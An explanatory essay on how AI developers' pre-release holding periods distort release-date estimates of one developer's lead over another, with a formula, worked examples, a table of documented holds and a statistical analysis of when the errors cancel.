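# When pre-release holding periods cancel out in estimates of an AI developer's lead

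## True lead, measured lead and holding period

An AI developer's lead is how much sooner it reaches a given level of capability than a rival does. Outsiders usually estimate leads by finding models of about equal ability from two developers and counting the months between their public release dates. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, used release dates to estimate that the best open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) were on average four months behind the best closed ones in the first five months of 2026.

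But a developer has its model before the release date. Companies test new models, adjust them and use them in-house before release, and some wait longer than others. A lead computed from release dates therefore combines the true lead with the difference between the two developers' waiting times, and a short formula can separate the two.

### Capability levels

To compare dates, an analyst needs a fixed mark that both developers pass. A *capability level* is such a mark: a fixed score on a test or index, which different developers reach on different dates. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one number. In Epoch AI's table GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, has a score of 150.0. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, has 151.6. At level 150, then, Moonshot's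 release came about eight and a half months after OpenAI's. (The four-month average is shorter partly because Epoch AI counts back only to the last day on which the best closed model was not yet significantly better than the best open one.)

Indices of this kind rest on item response theory, a method from educational testing. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes its own version in an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The method treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θ_i and each task j a difficulty δ_j, and the model solves the task with probability

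p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. Analysts estimate the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded results. On CAISI's published scale, 200 additional points triple the odds of solving a given task. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so Opus's odds were about three times as high.

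A simpler method uses no index. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, sets thresholds on each of 17 benchmarks, usually at every five percentage points, and finds the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. Scores rise in jumps as new models are released, so hardly any model lands exactly on a threshold, and the usual convention is to take the first model at or above it. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applies the same convention to another index, defining the gap as the open model's release date minus the earliest date on which any proprietary model had an equal or higher score.

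The scores also have errors. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5 runs from about 146 to 158. These errors affect which models count as equals and would remain even if every company released every model the day it was ready. The formula below takes the scores as given and deals only with the dates.

### From dates to leads

For a given developer and capability level, the *attainment date*, T, is the date the developer first has a model at that level, released or not. The *release date*, R, is the date outsiders can first use one of the developer's models at that level. The *holding period*, or *hold*, H, is the time between them, so R = T + H. A hold can be zero but not negative, because a developer cannot release a model it does not yet have.

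Developers commonly hold models for weeks or months before release. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI reported releasing after six months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 writes that Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company launched it on 7 April. The commentator adds that the February version may not have been the one Anthropic later described, which shows that a hold can be hard to date.

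A hold is defined for a developer and a level, not for a particular model. One researcher quoted in *AI Researchers' Views* expects companies to train a large model, keep it private, and sell cheaper models distilled from it (trained on its outputs). If the large model reaches a level in January and the company releases a distilled model at the same level in June, the hold at that level is five months, even if no outsider ever uses the large model.

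Now take two developers. The *leader*, A, attains the level first and the *follower*, B, attains it later. Either can also be a group, such as all US companies, in which case the group's attainment date is the earliest among its members, and likewise its release date. The *true lead*, L, is the follower's attainment date minus the leader's: L = T_B − T_A. The *measured lead*, M, is the follower's release date minus the leader's: M = R_B − R_A. Replacing each release date by attainment date plus hold gives

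M = (T_B + H_B) − (T_A + H_A)

M = (T_B − T_A) − H_A + H_B = L − H_A + H_B.

This is arithmetic and assumes nothing about why or how long a company waits. It applies to any two developers at any level that both have released. The error in the measured lead, M − L, equals the *hold difference*, H_B − H_A, which is the follower's hold minus the leader's.

*How far behind are open models* in effect measures the time from when a closed model crosses a threshold to when an open model does. The measured lead is too short if the leader holds its model back, because the interval starts late, and too long if the follower does, because the interval ends late.

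### A worked example

Suppose the leader reaches a level on 1 January and releases on 1 May, while the follower reaches the same level on 1 July and releases on 1 August. The true lead is six months, from January to July. An outsider who sees only the release dates measures a lead of three months, from May to August. The formula gives the same result: 6 − 4 + 1 = 3.

If the holding periods are swapped and the attainment dates stay the same, the leader waits one month and releases on 1 February, while the follower waits four months and releases on 1 November. The outsider now measures a lead of nine months (6 − 1 + 4), three times the earlier figure, although neither company builds models any faster or slower than before.

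The table adds some further cases. The true lead is six months in every row.

| Leader's hold | Follower's hold | Leader releases | Follower releases | Measured lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month | 1 May | 1 August | 3 months |
| 1 month | 4 months | 1 February | 1 November | 9 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 1 May | 1 November | 6 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 1 January, next year | 1 July, next year | 6 months |
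| 11 months | 12 months | 1 December | 1 July, next year | 7 months |

The measured lead is correct when the two holds are equal, too small when the leader holds longer, and too large when the follower does. Only the difference between the holds enters the formula, so the measured lead is still correct if both companies hold their models for a year, and holds of eleven and twelve months distort it less than holds of one and four. Long holds do delay what outsiders learn. In the fourth row, outsiders measure the lead correctly but learn of the leader's January model a year late.

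Because neither holding period can be negative, the measured lead can be shorter than the true lead by at most the leader's holding period, and longer by at most the follower's.

For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which crossed several of the same thresholds, on 20 January 2025. *How far behind are open models* counts this as a gap of about 4.3 months, which is a measured lead. The true lead would be about 6.3 months if OpenAI had held its model two months longer than DeepSeek held R1, and about 2.3 months if DeepSeek had held R1 two months longer. Even exact release dates cannot show which figure is correct.

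Most of those who comment on the direction of the error expect the leader to hold models longer. scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing in US companies could add a month to the American lead over China. Epoch AI cautions that its estimate may understate the gap between open and closed models, since leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models. Both are judgements about what companies probably do, and neither is based on a comparison of recorded holding periods on the two sides.

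Both scaling01 and *How far behind are open models* use *backward-looking gap* to mean how long ago the leader reached the level the follower has now. On the day the follower reaches a level, this gap is the true lead at that level. An analyst who uses release dates for both developers gets the measured lead instead. The forward-looking question of how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level requires a forecast.

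### Why outsiders use release dates, and who relies on the results

Release dates are public, but most attainment dates are not. According to Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney's commentary *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini spend months inside their companies before release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) observes that the public learns what a system can do when the company deploys it or shortly afterwards. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) found no standard procedure for reporting on models in internal use.

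Knowing one attainment date does not always help. scaling01 had an internal date for Mythos Preview but used the official launch date instead, partly because the corresponding internal dates for most other models are unknown. That caution is justified because an analyst who counts from the leader's attainment date to the follower's release date gets L + H_B, which overstates the lead by the length of the follower's hold. If the true lead is six months and both companies hold for four, comparing the two release dates gives the correct six months, while the mixed pair gives ten.

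Governments and companies use the resulting figures. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and NIST, the standards agency to which CAISI belongs, lists assessing the state of international AI competition among CAISI's tasks. In May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier. It compared publicly released models and noted that DeepSeek's performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. Axios' *AI+ Government* cited the figure in a report on US policy towards China, alongside Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remark that the two countries could agree on an AI safety protocol only because the United States was ahead. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, testified on the competition before a House select committee in April, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the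 US and China* puts the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) uses leads to argue for tighter export controls on chips. The company believes that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It describes current estimates of the lead, which are at least several months, as necessarily uncertain. Holding periods matter more when the lead is small. A three-month error, as in the worked example, is at most a quarter of a lead of 12 months or more, but three quarters of a four-month lead.

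### Error and bias

A *bias* is an error that does not average out over many measurements. A kitchen scale that reads a little high on one day and a little low on the next still gives a good average over a month. But if the scale reads 50 grams too high every time, the average will also be 50 grams too high.

Suppose an analyst measures the lead at ten capability levels. At five of them, the leader held its model two months longer than the follower did, and at the other five, the follower held its model two months longer. Each measured lead is off by two months, but the errors cancel, so the average is correct. If the leader held its model two months longer at all ten levels, the average would be two months too small, and adding a hundred more levels with the same pattern would not reduce the error.

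More data can make a biased figure look more trustworthy, because the usual margins of error shrink as cases are added. *How far behind are open models* draws 90% bands around trends fitted to about 110 data points. The bands describe the scatter among those points, so a difference in holding periods common to all of them would shift the trend and its band together without widening the band.

If the hold difference stays the same from one year to the next, it cancels out when the analyst subtracts one measured lead from another, so the change in the lead is correct even though both measured leads are wrong. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. If the hold difference stayed constant over that period, the true lead grew by the same amount as the measured lead. The true lead grew by more if closed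 developers began holding their models longer while open developers did not, and by less if closed developers began releasing sooner.

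## What counts as a holding period, and how long known ones lasted

The formula M = L − H_A + H_B treats attainment and release as single days, but a company builds a model over many months and often opens it to outsiders in steps. An analyst therefore has to choose which events start and end the holding period, and the choice can change its length greatly. OpenAI held o1, an early *reasoning model* (a model trained to work through a problem step by step before answering), for nine days or about ten months, depending on the starting event.

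### Where a hold can start

A company trains a large language model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In *post-training*, the company trains it further, for example to follow instructions, reason through problems or refuse harmful requests. A holding period could start when pretraining ends, when post-training ends, or when employees first use the model in their work.

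Internal use sometimes begins before post-training ends. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, quotes several system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic put several snapshots (copies saved partway through training) of Claude Opus 4.6 into provisional internal use during late-stage training. OpenAI refers to internal use of a "pre-final version" of GPT-5.5. Early copies like these may score lower than the version outsiders eventually get.

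Each of these events helps to locate the attainment date, though none of them is that date. Attainment comes after the end of pretraining for skills that post-training adds, such as step-by-step reasoning, but may nearly coincide with it for knowledge the model has already picked up from its training text. Counting from the end of pretraining therefore gives roughly the longest possible hold, at least for levels close to the finished model's score.

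Counting from an event that comes after attainment gives the shortest the hold can have been. A published score is the clearest example, because a developer that announces a score on day D must have had the model by then. In symbols, if T ≤ D, then

H = R − T ≥ R − D.

Most of the documented figures are limits of one kind or the other. Very few are direct measurements of a hold.

### Where a hold can end

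*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) studies how release policies affect attackers and defenders, and recommends recording four dates for every model: the announcement, the first day outsiders can use the model on the developer's servers, the first day they can download its weights, and the day a particular user can run it.

A model's announcement and the release of its weights can be months apart. OpenAI published GPT-2's largest version 264 days after announcing the model. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and let customers use it on its servers the same day, but published the weights eleven days later. Even then, few people could run the model themselves, since Moonshot recommends a cluster of at least 64 specialised chips. By contrast, Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss could be downloaded on the day they were announced.

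Commey counts from the announcement, so a same-day release does not mean the holding period was zero. The four developers had all five models before they announced them. Similarly, Kimi K3's eleven days are the gap between two possible ends of its holding period, and neither date shows how long Moonshot had the model before 16 July.

Some releases reach only selected customers at first. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity. Other releases arrive later in some countries. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Claude 3 Opus reached European users of Anthropic's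 web app 71 days after American users, but programmers in both places got access through the API (the interface for software developers) at the same time. The model's European release date therefore depends on whether one counts the app or the API.

### Using the same events for both developers

Suppose two companies each take two months from the end of pretraining to first internal use, two more to a limited launch, and one more to general access. Their holds are equal under any definition, so the hold difference is zero.

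Suppose the leader and the follower held their models for the same length of time, but an analyst finds different records for each. The analyst counts five months for the leader, from the end of pretraining to general access, and two months for the follower, from first internal use to the limited launch. The leader appears to have held its model three months longer, and if the analyst corrects the measured lead for this, the correction will wrongly add three months.

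The hold must end at the same release the analyst used to measure the lead. For Mythos Preview, 42 days passed between first internal use on 24 February 2026 and Anthropic's limited launch on 7 April. The company's first general release at a similar level, Claude Fable 5, came on 9 June, 105 days after first internal use. An analyst can use either date, because the later one makes the leader's hold 63 days longer and the measured lead 63 days shorter, so the estimate of the true lead stays the same. But an analyst who measures the lead from 7 April and corrects it with the 105-day hold overstates the true lead by 63 days.

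Using the same event for both companies can still leave an error in the estimate. If the analyst counts from first internal use, the result is the lead in first internal use. That equals the true lead only if both companies wait equally long after reaching the capability level before letting employees use the model.

### GPT-4, o1 and o3

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 "finished training in August of 2022". OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, 195 to 225 days later, depending on the day in August. The wording does not specify which stage of training had finished, and OpenAI kept testing and improving the model before release.

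In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders take August as the end of GPT-4's pretraining and put its release about seven months later. Pistillo writes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months. Together, these figures show that OpenAI had a model of roughly GPT-4's ability for about half a year before outsiders could use it. If late improvements raised GPT-4's scores, OpenAI had the highest-scoring version for less time.

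The holding period for o1 is much less clear. Buck and Anders write that OpenAI kept it secret for ten months. They count from November 2023, by which time a precursor known as Q\* existed, to the release of o1-preview on 12 September 2024. But a company can discover a method long before it has a model that uses the method well. A capability level is a score, so OpenAI had reached o1-preview's level by November 2023 only if some version of Q\* would have scored as high then. Buck and Anders give no evidence that it would have. If no version was that good yet, the hold was shorter than ten months.

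The date when outside testers received o1-preview gives a minimum for its holding period. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, received the model on 3 September 2024, nine days before its release, according to miclchen's collection *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. If that copy was as capable as the released one, the holding period for o1-preview's level of capability was between nine days and ten months, a range too wide to correct any lead estimate.

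OpenAI announced o3, the next model in the series, and published its scores on 20 December 2024. It released the model 117 days later, on 16 April 2025, the date under which METR's *Evaluation reports* lists METR's own tests of it. OpenAI must have reached the December scores by the day it announced them, so the hold at those levels lasted at least 117 days. If the version released in April was weaker than the one announced in December, the minimum still applies, because the hold would have lasted until a later release matched the December scores.

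Statements by executives can also roughly date a model's training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company had trained Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one in June 2024 and one in October, and Amodei did not make clear which he meant. The time from training to release was two to five months if he meant the first version, and six to nine months if he meant the second.

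### What outside testers' access dates show

Several developers let outside organisations test a model for dangerous abilities before release. If the copy the testers receive is already at the level in question, the developer has had a model at that level since at least the day they received it.

METR had access to GPT-5 four weeks before OpenAI released it. miclchen gives the exact dates, 10 July and 7 August 2025, which makes the hold at least 28 days. Other minimums in the same collection are shorter:

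- Claude Sonnet 4.5: 7 days (the UK's AI Security Institute had it from 22 September 2025)
- Claude Opus 4.5: 11 days (the same institute began testing on 13 November 2025)
- Claude Opus 4.6: 12 days (Apollo Research received a first version on 24 January 2026)

GPT-4o has the longest minimum holding period. Outside testers had versions of it from early March 2024, about two and a half months before the launch on 13 May. But OpenAI gave them snapshots from different stages of training, and the earliest ones may have been much less developed than the final model.

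miclchen compiled the collection with the help of an AI model, spot-checked it, and advises readers to consult the originals. For GPT-5 the four weeks match METR's own account. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) confirms that outside testers had Sonnet 4.5 for only one week.

These minimums can be far shorter than the true hold. METR's work on o3 lasted three weeks, which on its own would show only that OpenAI had the model for at least that long. The December announcement shows that OpenAI had reached o3's announced scores at least 117 days before the release, more than five times as long. A developer may keep a model for months and call in testers only in the last week, so a developer that gives testers little time does not necessarily hold its models for less time than others.

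A minimum can also be too high. *Expanding External Access* notes that a model may change significantly during the 20 business days before release, leaving testers with a version quite different from the final one. If METR's first copy of GPT-5 fell short of a given level and OpenAI reached that level a week later, the hold at that level could have been as short as 21 days.

The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most such tests. A developer that gave testers a nearly finished model for that long would hold it for at least four weeks. Based on the publicly known access dates, GPT-5 meets this minimum but the three Claude models above do not.

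### Holding a model and holding a level

A holding period is defined for a capability level, so it can differ from the hold on every model at that level. Suppose a company finishes model X in January and an equally capable model Y in March. It releases Y in April and X in June. The company held X for five months and Y for one. But it had a model at that level from January, and outsiders could use one from April, so the hold on the level was three months.

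Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview gives an exact date for first internal use, which developers rarely do. Anthropic first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems, then gave employees access to what it calls "the first early version". After finding that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, the company decided not to make it generally available.

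The 42 days to the limited launch are a minimum only if the February version was already as capable as the final one, which is uncertain. Anthropic ran the tests reported in the card on the final snapshot unless it states otherwise. Charnock and colleagues also quote Anthropic as writing that staff used the model widely "during the later stages of its development", so work on the model evidently continued while employees were using it.

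Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the general public, but it did release Fable 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes it as one of two configurations of a new model. The other, Mythos 5, has the same weights and fewer safeguards, and at launch only vetted partners could use it. scaling01 puts Mythos Preview at about 161 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Fable 5 at 160, with margins of error that overlap almost completely. If the two are equal, Anthropic kept that level of capability from the general public for 105 days.

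Lower levels can have shorter holds. Claude Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May, 93 days after 24 February, according to scaling01's count of days. The 105-day figure is therefore at least 12 days too long for any level that model reached.

For the general public, the release of Fable 5 ended the hold on Mythos Preview's level in general ability but not in cybersecurity. When Fable 5's safeguards detect a cybersecurity request, Anthropic's apps pass it to Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scores far above that level on tests of finding and exploiting software flaws, and modestly above Mythos Preview. An analyst measuring a lead in cyber capabilities therefore cannot use 9 June as the release date.

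Companies sometimes shelve a model altogether. Reuters wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). GPT-6.1 may never come out, but the holding period for its capability level will end when OpenAI releases any model that scores as high, whether a repaired version or a successor. Until then, outsiders can know only that the holding period is longer than the time elapsed so far.

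Other holds have also begun in public. In August 2025 AI Frontiers reported that OpenAI had a model capable of gold-medal performance in the most prestigious mathematics competition and would not release it for months. OpenAI released GPT-5 the same month, so it had just ended its hold on one level of general ability while still holding back a level of mathematical ability.

Such cases may become more common. Of 20 participants who clearly addressed the question in *AI Researchers' Views*, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. In July 2026, scaling01 argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were already holding back their best models because the legal position was uncertain, and presumed that both had finished their next models, GPT-6 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, as 9to5Mac (September 2026) reported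 in *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here*. If Fable 5.1 was finished when scaling01 wrote, Anthropic held it for at least six weeks.

Buck and Anders see the opposite trend, at least for now. They think pressure from competitors leads companies to release most models fairly soon after training and evaluating them. But evaluation happens after the company has the model, so it is part of the hold, and their view is compatible with holds of several weeks. They also guess that working inside an AI company is worth about as much as seeing outside information two and a half months early. That figure includes the value of knowing about training methods, safety work and the company's attitudes, so it is not an estimate of the average hold.

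### Do Chinese developers release faster?

Most of the evidence so far concerns American companies, which are usually the leaders in published comparisons. The formula depends equally on the follower's holding period, but information about that is scarce.

Nathan Lambert makes the most direct claim in *5 Thoughts on Kimi K2 Thinking*, published in his newsletter Interconnects in late 2025. He writes that Chinese labs "definitely release their models way faster" and guesses that Anthropic takes longest, sometimes months, with OpenAI somewhere in the middle. Lambert knows the field well and later visited several Chinese labs, including Moonshot. But he gives no completion date for any Chinese model and no figure for how much faster the labs are, so his ranking is an informed opinion about the direction of the difference that an analyst cannot convert into days.

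One of his observations limits how long some Chinese holds could have been. He writes that some labs started building large models only after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and that many Chinese companies needed just six months to come close to the best open models. A lab that started from nothing and released such a model six months later must have held it for less than six months, because building it took part of that time. This rules out only very long holds at newcomers.

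Outside testing provides minimum holding periods for GPT-5 and several Claude models, but none for the DeepSeek and Qwen (Alibaba) models that METR evaluated. METR's list of evaluations describes its work on OpenAI's models and most of its work on Anthropic's as partnerships, but it marks DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and a later report on DeepSeek and Qwen "no company involvement". METR's report on R1 is dated 5 March 2025, more than six weeks after the model's release. A tester who gets a model only after release can't tell from that how long the developer had it. Comparing recorded holding periods would therefore make Chinese labs look faster even if they were not.

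Some Chinese releases also seem to be slow. Lambert described DeepSeek V4 as "constantly pending" in late 2025. In July 2026, two months after CAISI evaluated V4 Pro, Interconnects reported that DeepSeek still labelled V4 a preview. Neither fact proves a long hold. If DeepSeek was late because it was still training the model, the delay pushed back the attainment date without lengthening the hold. An outsider would need to know when training ended to tell whether the release itself was slow.

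Alibaba is an example of how much the choice of end date matters for Chinese companies. Interconnects notes that it has usually offered its largest models only through its cloud service. In July 2026, it announced that it would publish the weights of Qwen 3.8. The holds on its largest earlier models ended when the cloud service began offering them, if the end date is the first paid use. If the end date is the release of downloadable weights, those holds ended only when Alibaba published the weights of another model that was as good, or they have not ended yet. Comparisons of open and closed models have to use the release of weights as the end date.

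Chinese labs have probably held models for less time than Anthropic or OpenAI. Lambert's judgement supports this, and nothing in the dated evidence contradicts it. But the size of the difference is unknown, and holding periods may vary as much among Chinese labs as they do among American ones.

### The documented cases

The table lists the cases with usable dates through the end of September 2026. A range of days means the source gives only the month in which the interval began.

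| Model | Start used | End used | Days | Source | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Announcement | Largest weights published | 264 | Commey | Exact interval, but OpenAI had the model before the announcement |
| GPT-4 | End of training, August 2022 | General release, 14 March 2023 | 195–225 | *GPT-4 Technical Report* | Developer's own statement; stage of training unclear |
| GPT-4o | Testers' access, early March 2024 | Launch, 13 May 2024 | About 75 | miclchen | Inferred; early snapshots may have been weaker |
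| o1-preview | Precursor, November 2023 | Release, 12 September 2024 | 287–316 | Buck and Anders | Weak; dates a method, not a score |
| o1-preview | METR's access, 3 September 2024 | Release, 12 September 2024 | 9 | miclchen | Minimum |
| o3 | Scores announced, 20 December 2024 | Release, 16 April 2025 | 117 | OpenAI's announcement; METR | Good; minimum for the announced scores |
| GPT-5 | METR's access, 10 July 2025 | Release, 7 August 2025 | 28 | METR; miclchen | Good as a minimum |
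| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Testers' access, 22 September 2025 | Release, 29 September 2025 | 7 | miclchen | Minimum |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Start of outside testing, 13 November 2025 | Release, 24 November 2025 | 11 | miclchen | Minimum |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Testers' access, 24 January 2026 | Release, 5 February 2026 | 12 | miclchen | Minimum |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use, 24 February 2026 | Limited launch, 7 April 2026 | 42 | Anthropic | Exact dates; February version may have been weaker |
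| Level of Mythos Preview | First internal use, 24 February 2026 | General release of Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 105 | Anthropic; Anthropic | As above; assumes that Fable 5 is equally capable |
| Kimi K3 | Hosted access, 16 July 2026 | Weights published, 27 July 2026 | 11 | Commey | Exact dates, but time before 16 July unknown |

Averaging the figures in the last few columns would mean little, because the rows measure different things. The seven days for Sonnet 4.5 and the seven months for GPT-4 are counted from different starting events, so they do not show that holds shortened thirtyfold in three years. If OpenAI had published only the date outsiders began testing GPT-4, its figure might be much smaller.

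The models are also not a random sample. Buck and Anders picked GPT-4 and o1 as striking examples of what insiders had known early. Anthropic published a detailed history of Mythos Preview because it had decided, unusually, not to release the model widely. Holding periods in such cases were probably longer than most. Commey chose five releases to illustrate different routes to publication and warns that they cannot show how common each route is. The collection by miclchen includes only models for which someone disclosed how long testers had access, and many developers disclose nothing.

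Only one row concerns a Chinese developer, and it has no start date for the hold. Google and xAI have no rows. The table is good evidence that leading American companies have sometimes held models for three months or more, but it cannot show how long a typical hold lasts or whether leaders hold their models longer than followers.

### Where internal dates are disclosed

System cards are the main public source of information on holding periods, but the examples in Pistillo show that they vary in how much detail they give. Anthropic wrote that it had used versions of Claude Opus 4.7 "substantially internally" before release, which confirms a holding period but not its length. The card for Mythos Preview is unusual in giving a specific day.

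Governments receive information that the public does not. According to Charnock and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to assess the risk of catastrophe from internal use of their models and to send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every quarter. The EU's code of practice asks developers for reports on each model, including how they have used it and expect to use it. Neither specifies which facts about internal use a developer must disclose or make public, so a developer could apparently comply with both without stating the day employees first used a model. Pistillo regards it as an open question whether the EU's AI Act, the law behind the code, covers purely internal use at all.

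Charnock and colleagues list what developers should report about internal models, including their scores on public tests of AI research ability, their relation to released models and the share of computing power they use. The list omits the date of first internal use, but the researchers suggest that developers report test scores after every major update to an internal model, or every 90 days if that is sooner. Regular scores would be more useful than a date of first use, because someone with access to them could tell to within 90 days when a model reached a given level. The researchers expect developers to give the more sensitive details only to regulators and trusted third parties, in which case analysts who rely on public sources would still lack them.

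## Cancellation in every case, on average, and in the typical case

People who say that two developers' holding periods "cancel out" may mean any of three things. *Exact cancellation* means that the two holding periods are equal in a given case, so the measured lead in that case is correct. *Average cancellation* means that measured leads are right on average, though each may be wrong. *Median cancellation* means that a measured lead is as likely to be too long as too short. For a given pair of developers, one kind of cancellation can occur without the others.

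The kind of cancellation that matters depends on the question. CAISI's figure of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro is a single comparison, so it is wrong by any difference between the two holding periods. Epoch AI's four months is an average over many days, so errors in opposite directions could offset each other. To judge whether a single estimate is more likely too high or too low, an analyst needs to know about the median error.

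### Equal holds and equal means

Outsiders can rarely check whether H_A = H_B, because they would need both attainment dates, and anyone who has both can calculate the true lead directly. A rule that made every developer wait the same fixed time would make the two equal, but the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice are only a minimum.

Average cancellation requires less. The error in a measured lead is H_B − H_A, and the mean of a difference always equals the difference of the means:

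E[M − L] = E[H_B] − E[H_A],

where E stands for the mean over many cases. The mean error is zero whenever the two mean holds are equal. It does not matter whether one company's holds vary more than the other's, or whether the two holds are related. (Epidemiologists use the same fact when they substitute the time between two patients' first symptoms for the time between their infections, as Britton and Scalia Tomba (2018), in *Estimation in emerging epidemics*, explain.)

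The mean error can be zero even though nearly every estimate is wrong in the same direction. Suppose the leader holds its models for 1 month with probability 0.9 and for 11 months with probability 0.1, while the follower always holds for 2 months. The leader's mean hold is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2 months, the same as the follower's, so the mean error is zero. But nine estimates in ten overstate the lead by 1 month, and one in ten understates it by 9 months.

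With few comparisons, even the average is unreliable. If an analyst averages ten independent comparisons and the leader held its model for 11 months in k of them, the average error is 1 − k months. The chance that none of the ten includes an 11-month hold is 35%, and every estimate is then a month too long. The chance of exactly one such hold is 39%, and the average is then correct. The chance of two or more is 26%, and the average is then at least a month too short. If the true lead was the same each time, an analyst whose sample included no long holds would have ten identical estimates and no sign that they were wrong.

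Occasional long holds, such as the one on the level of Claude Mythos Preview, could have this effect in practice because they raise a company's mean hold but leave its typical hold about the same.

### When the typical error is zero

Holding periods are certain to cancel in the median if the leader's and the follower's are independent draws from the same distribution. If the leader holds its model for 1 month and the follower for 4, the measured lead is 3 months too long. The reverse is just as likely and makes the measured lead 3 months too short. Every possible error has an equally likely opposite, so the error is symmetric about zero and its median is zero.

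Lévy (2008), in *Use of the median in physics and astronomy*, proves this in one line: if X and Y are independent and have the same continuous distribution, whatever its shape, they are equally likely to be the smaller of the two. *Extracting information from random data* (2016) uses the term *symmetrization* for subtracting an independent copy of a random quantity from the original, because the result is symmetric however lopsided the original was.

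The lopsided holds in the earlier example therefore cancel out on average and in the typical case if both companies have them. If the follower also holds for 1 month with probability 0.9 and for 11 months with probability 0.1, independently of the leader, the measured lead is right 82% of the time. It is ten months too long 9% of the time and ten months too short another 9%.

A proof in *Exact Inference in Fixed-Effect Regressions with Concentrated Identifying Variation* (2026) requires only that the two holds be *exchangeable*, not that they be independent. Exchangeable means that swapping the two values leaves the probability of every combination unchanged. Exchangeable holds can be closely related, for example because both companies hold their models longer in some years than in others.

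But two related holds can have the same distribution and still fail. Suppose three combinations are equally likely:

- The leader holds for 1 month and the follower for 2.
- The leader holds for 2 months and the follower for 3.
- The leader holds for 3 months and the follower for 1.

Each company holds its models for one, two and three months equally often. Even so, the measured lead is one month too long in two cases out of three and two months too short in the third.

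Equal median holds do not guarantee cancellation in the typical case either. The difference between two means is the mean difference, but Lévy stresses that this does not generally hold for medians. Suppose the leader holds for 1, 3 or 4 months and the follower for 2, 3 or 8, with each length equally likely and the two holds independent. Both medians are 3 months. Of the nine possible combinations, five overstate the lead, three understate it and one gives the correct lead. The median error is an overstatement of one month.

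The table lists these examples with two simpler ones. The holds in each row are independent. A plus sign means the measured lead is too long.

| Leader's hold | Follower's hold | Mean error | Median error | Estimates that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 months | Always 3 months | 0 | 0 | All |
| 1 month (90%) or 11 months (10%) | 1 month (90%) or 11 months (10%) | 0 | 0 | 82% |
| 1 month (90%) or 11 months (10%) | Always 2 months | 0 | +1 month | None |
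| Always 2 months | 2 months (90%) or 12 months (10%) | +1 month | 0 | 90% |
| 1, 3 or 4 months, equally likely | 2, 3 or 8 months, equally likely | +1.7 months | +1 month | 11% |

In the fourth row, nine estimates in ten are exactly right, but an average over many of them would be a month too long.

Two companies with similar products, testers and legal duties might have holding periods that follow nearly the same distribution. An American leader and a Chinese follower probably do not, if Chinese labs usually release sooner. Even OpenAI's and Anthropic's distributions would differ if Nathan Lambert is right that Anthropic takes the longest to release its models.

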